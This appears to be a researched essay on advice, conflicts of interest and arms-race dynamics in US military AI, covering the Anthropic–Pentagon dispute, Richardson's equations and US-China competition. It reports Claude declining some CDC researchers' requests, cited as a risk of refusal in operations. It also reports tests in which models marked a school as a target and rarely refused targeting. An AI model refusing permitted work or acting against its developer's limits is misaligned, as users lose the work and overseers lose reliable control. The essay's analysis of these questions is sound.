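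In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to remain a Pentagon supplier while limiting what the Pentagon could do with its Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

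Anthropic had little ability to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and could not alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under this clause the law, not the supplier, determines what the Pentagon may do with a model.

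Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible, so a lawful use could still be dangerous.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

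Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth formally labelled it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the label, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

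The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump gave it six months to stop, and its forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). So the Pentagon depended on Anthropic as well as on Palantir, whose Maven system had used Claude.

### What the courts decided

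Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the courts reached opposite results on the same facts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
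| Who can create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the label and the wider bans | Upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts |

Two of the three appeals court judges held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, while the third thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

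The courts also saw the evidence differently. According to Steptoe, the appeals court majority in Washington relied on two incidents. Claude had declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had reportedly objected that its terms did not permit an operation the Pentagon was considering. The majority therefore found Hegseth's fear of a refusal during an operation reasonable. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation at issue. The appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it deferred to him on national security.

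On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

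For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but it cannot stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

### A warning or a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A commander also can't easily plan around software whose supplier may object to the plan. Michael has said that Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception to its limits.

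Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but she objected to the penalties that went well beyond declining to buy from Anthropic.

Michael has since described the restrictions in broader terms. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. In his account of the negotiations, Lin mentions only two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop: the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

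Tests by Vals, an AI evaluation start-up, give some support to Anthropic's claim about reliability. Vals gave leading models satellite photographs of the Minab school and the military compound beside it, and asked them to mark military targets. International Business Times UK reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The tests were simplified and did not show that any of these models played a part in the real strike.

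The results are also awkward for Anthropic, whose models seldom refused to pick targets even though the company says its rules forbid such use. A government could not have relied on the supplier's safeguards to prevent this misuse.

Anthropic has its own interests, since a reputation for caution may help it attract customers and staff. But it says the Pentagon's label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Advice that costs the adviser money deserves extra weight, as did the laser physicist Yevgeny Velikhov's advice to Gorbachev against a crash programme of laser weapons.

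The dispute may also discourage other suppliers from warning the Pentagon about uses they consider unsafe, because they have seen Anthropic lose its contracts. Some may still raise problems in private. But if the Pentagon keeps only the suppliers that accept every lawful use, it will probably hear fewer warnings from the people who know the models best.

### The case for using company experts

Defenders of these ties usually argue that the expertise is now in companies. Private firms build the most capable AI models and pay far more than the government can. A panel with no industry members might have avoided conflicts of interest but given worse technical advice. CNBC noted that the NSCAI was by design an outside group of industry participants.

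Suppliers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to consult them about what a model can do and how it fails. Amodei based his case on this kind of knowledge when he wrote to Michael about Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Such knowledge is a much weaker reason to let suppliers recommend how much the government should spend or how it should fight, because building a language model teaches an engineer little about whether China will respond to an American programme.

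The government also has more expertise than this defence suggests. Before each new Claude model went into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it without Anthropic's supervision, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Universities and government laboratories employ people who understand the technology, although many of them also receive money from AI companies.

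### Do such ties change decisions?

Research in other fields suggests that private suppliers can influence advice. The clearest evidence about advisory committees comes from medicine, where members declare their interests and vote in public. A 2014 study by the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by the experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on whether to approve drugs. A typical member with no financial ties voted for the drug's maker about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for one with ties only to that maker. On a committee of twelve, one such member would add about a tenth of a vote in the maker's favour on average, which would seldom change the result.

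Members with ties to several competing drug companies showed no such bias. Competing interests partly cancel out when a committee judges one company's product, but they are less likely to in a body like the NSCAI or the Group of Personalities, because its members' companies may compete for contracts but all gain from a bigger budget.

The economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found that a company's share price rose slightly when a president nominated someone connected with it to a senior post at the Pentagon. Investors evidently expected the company to benefit, but share prices can't show whether the connection later changed any official's decisions.

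Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of advice on military AI. There have been only a few advisory boards on the subject, and they rarely publish how each member voted. A researcher would also need to compare advisers who have ties to suppliers with equally expert advisers who have none, and the second group is small.

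## Do advisers cause arms races, or respond to them?

An adviser or supplier can persuade the Pentagon to buy more military AI, but this contributes to an arms race only if China buys more in response. Scholars disagree about how strongly rivals respond to each other, and therefore about how much blame advisers deserve.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that rivals arm in response to each other. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the First World War that armaments on one side made armaments on the other unavoidable, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Before the war, Britain followed an explicit rule of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

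Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that arming can be a state's best choice even if it provokes a war. If most build-ups suit a state's real situation, advisers make little difference, because any competent government facing the same threat would build up in much the same way.

A second explanation is that arms programmes come from inside each country. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action–reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", citing research on how particular weapons came about. In his view, armed forces, laboratories and companies pursue what they already wanted and cite the rival mainly as a justification. DARPA's Robert Kahn fits this description, since he kept the same three fields of research when he changed the threat he cited from Japan to the Soviet Union.

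Hawks can also use the domestic explanation. Keith Payne's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) challenges the idea that the Soviets built weapons in response to American ones. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets kept building whether the United States built or cut. If so, the United States could build weapons without provoking the Soviets and gained nothing from restraint.

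The third explanation combines the other two. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring argued in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998) that a long rivalry becomes part of each country's institutions. Domestic groups use the rival as their best argument for new programmes, and those programmes then give their counterparts abroad the same argument. Reagan's missile defence plan, for example, gave this argument to the four Chinese scientists whose letter led to the 863 Program. Advisers matter most in this account, because they tell a government how seriously to take the other side's actions.

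The explanations predict different things:

| Event | Rivalry drives the race | Domestic interests drive it | They reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cuts its forces | The country cuts too | Little changes | The country cuts, but late and by less |
| Domestic supporters of a weapon lose influence | Little changes | The country builds less | The country builds less, and the rival may follow |
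| Alarmist advisers win an argument | Little changes for long | The country builds more, but the rival does not respond | Both build more, and the advisers appear to have been right |

History gives some support to each explanation. American military spending fell by about a third, after inflation, between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s as the Soviet threat disappeared, and the domestic explanation cannot easily account for that fall. But Kennedy's missile build-up continued after the missile gap had vanished, and Herbert York found that Truman's announcement of the hydrogen bomb did not start the Soviet effort to build one. The combined explanation fits more of these cases, partly because its predictions are vaguer and so harder to prove wrong.

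### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began working out a mathematical theory of arms races while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described how two countries' levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change over time:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much the expense and fatigue of keeping up its own arms restrain each country. The fixed motives, *g* and *h*, are grievances or ambitions that exist whatever arms the other side has.

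Suppose both countries have a reaction of 0.5, a restraint of 1 and a fixed motive of 1. Their arms levels stop changing when *x* = 0.5*y* + 1 and *y* = 0.5*x* + 1, so both countries settle at 2.

Now suppose that advisers persuade the first country to react more strongly, which raises *k* to 0.8. If the rival stayed at 2, the first country would settle at 2.6. But a rival facing 2.6 wants 2.3, which makes the first country want 2.84, and so on until the first country has 3 and the rival 2.5. The advice directly causes 0.6 of the first country's increase of 1, and the rival's response adds the other 0.4. The advisers can then cite the rival's 25% increase as confirmation of their warning, even though their advice caused it.

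If advisers in both countries raise the reaction to 0.8, both settle at 5. At 0.9 they settle at 10.

The two countries settle at a stable level only if the product of their restraints is greater than the product of their reactions (*ab* > *kl*). In the first example *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, and the advisers raise *kl* only to 0.4, still below *ab*. If both restraints were 1 and both reactions were 1 or more, the two countries would keep arming without limit.

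An arms race can start in this model even when neither side has an aggressive motive. Suppose both reactions are 1.5, restraint is still 1 and both fixed motives are −1, meaning that each country would like to disarm. They disarm if both start at 1.9, but if both start at 2.1, each finds the other too threatening and they arm without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggression "is really only defensiveness".

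### What is wrong with the model

Richardson tested his equations on the years before 1914. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million on defence in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The more they spent, the faster their spending grew, and the points on his graph lay almost on a straight line. Its slope implied that the countries reacted to each other's spending more strongly than they restrained their own, so the race was unstable. But the graph had only four points, and he acknowledged that other wars had begun without an arms race.

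A larger problem is that different causes can produce the same figures. In the earlier example, suppose the first country's reaction stays at 0.5 but its fixed motive rises from 1 to 1.75, perhaps because a contractor has won over the legislature. The two countries again settle at 3 and 2.5. An outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell whether advisers exaggerated the threat from the rival or a contractor lobbied successfully.

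Researchers could tell the two causes apart if the rival cut its arms by 1 for reasons of its own. The first country would initially want to cut by 0.8 if its reaction to the rival had grown stronger, but by only 0.5 if its fixed motive had. Researchers seldom get such a clean test, because other things change at the same time and both countries may be responding to a third country.

Smith finds only limited statistical evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers must also choose what to count as arms, which period to study and what delays to assume, which gives them a lot of freedom to find the result they expected. With three countries, each pair can be stable even when all three together are not.

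Richardson said that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Advisers are supposed to do that thinking, so the model leaves out what they might contribute. It still shows how a small change on one side can grow, and why it matters whether the other side reacts.

### Are the United States and China in a military AI race?

China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, while its consumer prices hardly changed. By Michael Wallace's test, that growth is faster than normal but below the 10% that marks an arms race. The announced budget also omits a lot of military spending. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China spent 40 to 90% more than it announced, and the low and high ends of that estimate differ by more than $100 billion.

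Estimates of Chinese spending on military AI are even less certain. One study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put China's spending on defence AI research in 2018 at between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion. Another, from 2021, used public purchasing records to estimate that Chinese forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment, excluding secret contracts. Neither figure is comparable with the $13.4 billion in the American budget for fiscal 2026, most of which is for unmanned aircraft. Both estimates are also too old to show whether Chinese spending jumped in response to American spending, as an arms race would require.

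The United States has put more military AI into visible use than China has. American forces used Maven in a war in 2026, whereas China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how well Chinese systems would perform. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reported in 2026 that China was deploying autonomous drones quickly, building drone swarms into its military doctrine and using DeepSeek's models in military healthcare. The healthcare use would be of little concern to an American commander. Much of the evidence for the drone claims comes from American intelligence agencies, which have good sources but work for one of the competitors.

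The Chinese and American governments both say they want to lead in AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 to speed up work on unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces. The American AI plan of July 2025 more bluntly described "a race to achieve global dominance", as Klare notes. Leadership in AI is a broader aim than military advantage, but neither government separates the two.

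The American and Chinese governments' behaviour is less consistent than their language. The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. By mid-2026 Nvidia had delivered none, because the Chinese government was steering its companies towards Chinese chips. China was therefore accepting slower progress in the short term to become less dependent on American suppliers.

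The two countries are clearly competing, and each has the other in mind. The evidence doesn't show an arms race in Wallace's sense, mainly because nobody outside the Chinese government knows what China spends on military AI.

### Who advises Beijing

Chinese leaders get some of their advice on AI at "collective study sessions" of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, where an expert gives a lecture and makes recommendations. Gao Wen, a computer scientist, lectured at the session on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision and driverless vehicles, at the one in April 2025. A public record of each session gives Xi Jinping's conclusions but not the expert's recommendations.

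In 2017 China's government set up an expert committee, led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe, to advise on its AI plan. For advice on military uses, the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has its own science and technology commission. The Academy of Military Sciences studies how AI might change warfare.

Some Chinese advisers sound much like American ones. According to Abiri, Gao wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms company Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He had as much reason as a Palantir executive to expect a large market for them.

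American researchers can read a commission's report, watch a hearing or sue for records. Chinese deliberations are much more secret, and Abiri points out that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and changes in its rules. Some Chinese scientists may have argued privately for restraint, as Velikhov did in Moscow, but no public record shows whether any did.

### How American statements figure in Chinese arguments

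Chinese military writers paid close attention to American plans for AI. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that American military initiatives and AlphaGo had both influenced their early thinking. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat a leading Go player in 2016, was a commercial research project with no military purpose, so a country's civilian research can also alarm a rival's advisers.

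Chinese diplomats use American policy to justify China's own. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' progress. He meant the United States, which had restricted China's access to advanced chips nine months earlier. In April 2025 Xi urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. The American restrictions strengthened the case for this, although China had wanted to make more of its own chips since at least 2015.

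The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence probably influenced the chip restrictions. If so, American advisers also gave Chinese advocates of self-reliance a better argument. The 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme could have the same effect, but nobody has shown that it changed a Chinese decision.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Three papers argue that the United States would be wrong to race even if it could win. All three are mainly about advanced AI in general or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so their arguments apply less directly to drones and targeting software.

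In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions made by advocates of racing to build superintelligence make such a race extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. The United States could avoid an attack if China could steal the research and keep up, but then the United States would gain little from racing. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be hard to conceal. China might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself, but in that case the United States would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work.

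A decisive advantage also implies very rapid progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. That speed leaves engineers little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be especially dangerous. Even if it stayed under control, whoever ran it would gain enormous power inside the United States, which could destroy the democracy the project was meant to protect.

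Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields an average of 10*p* and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above about 11%, so inspections would not have to be very reliable.

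This result depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if *p* were above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually have in mind. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether winning would be safe. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument that people who expect a decisive advantage should also expect serious danger, but they cannot show how that danger compares with the gain from winning.

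They also accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, which would need enormous data centres, but concede this could change if developers learn to spread the work across many sites. Most of what the Pentagon is buying is the kind of AI they consider hard to control.

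Abiri challenges a narrower claim, that a country has to give up safety rules to win. The claim holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the speed gained makes the country safer. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are false, because AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and removing safeguards makes it easier for everyone to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons.

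His evidence about companies supports the explanation that domestic interests and rivalry reinforce each other. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and used the same submission to complain about regulation by US states. Google called for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Both companies may have believed the warnings, but they would have wanted relief from state laws even without competition from China.

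Abiri finds a similar but weaker pattern in China, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI. But it kept strict controls on content and may have relaxed the other rules mainly to help its economy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, argues that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the technology. Losing control would harm both the United States and China, whoever was ahead. The paper also argues that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence. It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and it attributes the idea of a race mostly to Americans, many of them in the technology industry. If the idea takes hold, China may feel it has to race too.

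That paper's evidence is more convincing about superintelligence than about military AI, since Xi has openly called for intelligent combat forces. A lack of visible secrecy is also weak evidence that no programme exists, because a well-hidden one would leave few signs. But the history of the missile gap is a reason not to treat missing evidence as proof that a programme exists.

### Would China press on regardless?

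The strongest objection to all three papers is that China is close behind and will continue whatever the United States does. In their March 2026 assessment, American intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI. According to Klare, former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer wrote that Beijing was "already racing" to build advanced AI for cyber operations and might be closer than many in Washington hoped.

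The Cipher Brief cites estimates that the best openly available Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told the site that China also has models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article dismissed talk of an "AI gap" because the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent, but that argument looks weaker now.

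A gap of a few months between models is a poor guide to the military balance, though, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. China could therefore overtake the United States by adopting AI faster, but the United States could also spend a few months on testing without losing much.

Being close behind is also different from pressing on regardless. Richardson's equations show why the difference matters. Suppose China's reaction to American arms is zero and its fixed motive is 2. With the original American values, both countries still settle at 2, exactly as they did when China's reaction was 0.5 and its motive was 1. An American analyst looking at the totals could not tell which China he was facing, but the right advice would differ:

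| American reaction | If China responds (reaction 0.5, motive 1) | If China presses on regardless (reaction 0, motive 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | US 1.3, China 1.7 | US 1.4, China 2 |
| 0.5 | US 2, China 2 | US 2, China 2 |
| 0.8 | US 3, China 2.5 | US 2.6, China 2 |

If China builds at the same pace whatever the United States does, American restraint leaves the United States further behind, and an American build-up gains more relative to China because it provokes no Chinese increase. If China responds to what the United States does, the United States loses less ground through restraint, and part of any build-up only offsets the Chinese increase it caused. Advocates of speed who say that China will never slow down are therefore assuming that domestic causes drive China's programme, so they cannot also claim that American pressure changes what China builds.

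China's pursuit of AI seems to be partly independent of American choices and partly a response to them. China published its AI plan in 2017, a year before Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and seven years before anyone on an official American commission proposed a new Manhattan Project. American advisers did not create China's ambition and would not have ended it by staying silent. But Chinese officers studied American plans, Chinese diplomats quote American restrictions, and in 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that people should control nuclear weapons. American choices seem to affect how fast China moves and which technologies it favours, and these are also the choices American advisers have the best chance of influencing.

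## What makes advice on military competition more reliable?

A government that does not know how China will respond to its military AI programmes has to rely partly on its advisers' judgement. Several safeguards could make that judgement more reliable. Researchers have tested two of them, disclosure and organised dissent, in experiments, mostly on students and managers. The evidence for the others comes mainly from history, law and research on forecasting.

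### Balanced membership

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires committees to be "fairly balanced" but does not specify which groups must balance each other. *The Federal Advisory Committee System* suggests that a balanced committee broadly represents the sectors of society with an interest in its subject. Judges have found the rule hard to apply. In 1989, three federal appeals judges considered a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One thought the law gave courts no usable standard for judging balance, another thought the committee was balanced enough, and the third thought its membership broke the law.

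Advisers with different interests may still hold the same view of a rival. A committee drawn from Palantir, the Navy, a university and a trade union would look balanced even if all four members were sure China was about to win. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a government learns most from advisers who would err in opposite directions.

Advisers also differ in what they know. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) models a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a more biased one or both. The like-minded adviser may mostly repeat what the leader already knows, while the more biased one may have independent information. A defence secretary who reads intelligence reports on China every day might therefore learn more from an economist who tracks Chinese chip purchases than from a like-minded retired admiral, even if the economist dislikes military spending.

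### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The listener is supposed to hear about the adviser's stake and discount the advice accordingly. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. Cain and his colleagues paid 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to act as advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

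Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of these advisers had this incentive disclosed in large bold type under their suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
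| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by $4. The estimators discounted those suggestions by only about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the increase. Cain and his colleagues say advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

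The evidence that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more is stronger than the evidence that it made estimators discount the advice more, because only the first effect was statistically significant. The increase in estimators' errors was also significant. Estimators tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth. This is why the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off.

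A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so advisers had some reason to protect their reputations. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000.

A warning may also fail to stop a number from influencing people. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that whoever supplied the figure wanted to push their answer up or down. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An inflated count of Chinese drones could similarly influence an official who knows that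 its supplier sells drones.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain is defending his own result, but the point applies to military advice because most advisers with a stake probably believe what they recommend.

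Disclosing conflicts of interest is still useful, because journalists and rival advisers can also use the information. But an official who learns that an estimate comes from an interested party needs a second estimate from someone else.

### Recusal

The psychologist Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the coin experiment, concludes in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that reformers should focus more on eliminating conflicts of interest than on disclosing them. Recusal eliminates conflicts from a particular decision by excluding anyone who could gain from it.

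Recusal works less well for broad advice. A recusal rule could have kept Eric Schmidt out of a decision about Beacon, the freight start-up he invested in, but it could hardly have kept him out of the request for $40 billion for AI research, which was central to the commission he chaired. On such questions, company experts could testify about their models and leave the spending recommendation to people with no stake in it.

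### Organised dissent

In 1986 the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to reach a decision by having groups of business students work on a company's strategy. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members proposed a plan and others attacked it. In structured debate, which researchers call "dialectical inquiry", two sides built opposing plans on opposing assumptions and debated them. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

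Structured debate and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus and brought out better assumptions. Structured debate brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, probably because the critics had to build a case of their own. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again, which may be why leaders seldom organise conflict among their advisers.

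In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either kind of conflict did better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. The discomfort of conflict may be avoidable, since participants in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), an experiment with students and managers, liked structured debate best.

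A person who really disagrees is a more effective critic than someone playing devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference.

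Governments have found it hard to organise even artificial dissent. William Colby, the CIA director who later refused the request for Team B, proposed a devil's advocate for American intelligence after the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. According to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, officials never carried out his proposal, but its lessons influenced later bodies such as the CIA's Red Cell, created after the attacks of September 2001.

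### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", a system in which presidents hear from real opponents. The president has to make sure somebody argues for each serious option, reduce large inequalities between the advocates, and correct failures in the process before they affect the decision.

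George's conditions are demanding. Advocates need comparable expertise, information, staff and influence. In the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, he counts access to the president and allies in Congress among an advocate's resources. The debate needs enough time, and a senior official must supervise it. George gave this job to the national security adviser, whom he called the "custodian". The custodian should not also advise on policy, defend existing policy in public, look after the president's political power or carry out decisions.

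By that standard, the Pentagon's arrangements for AI are poor. Emil Michael has too many other roles in the department's AI programmes to be a neutral organiser of a debate about speed.

The historical evidence is encouraging but thin. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, contrasts two decisions on Vietnam. In 1954 Eisenhower had advisers with conflicting views argue in front of him, and decided against sending ground troops. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson discouraged debate and escalated the war. But the two presidents faced different situations and may have wanted different things. George also concedes that nobody in the vigorous debate of 1954 had an adequate analysis of the situation, and a well-run debate between badly informed people can still lead to a bad decision.

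The political scientist I. M. Destler, cited in George's notes, credited Nixon's system of formal reviews with an important part in ending the American biological weapons programme. Only the Army really wanted the weapons, but the issue had not reached the president before because neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of recommending a change.

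In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested the strategy on four foreign policy issues from President Carter's first two years. It did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. In such cases, the custodian could help by breaking George's rule against joining the argument. Moens concluded that presidents must insist on a reasonable range of opinion when they appoint advisers.

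### Why like-minded critics are little use

An outside review is useful only if the critics might have reached a different verdict. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an intelligence estimate of a rival is too low. A fair critic says "too low" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it isn't. If this critic says "too low", the official should now put the chance at 80%.

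Now suppose the official picks a critic known for calling almost every estimate too low. This critic says so 95% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it isn't. The same verdict now raises the chance that the estimate is too low to only about 53%. Adding more critics of the same kind helps little, because they are likely to be wrong on the same occasions.

Team B had this weakness, since all its members took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. A panel of only disarmament campaigners would have it too. Such a review can do harm, because an official who mistakes a predictable verdict for an independent one becomes more confident without learning much.

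### Independent cost estimates

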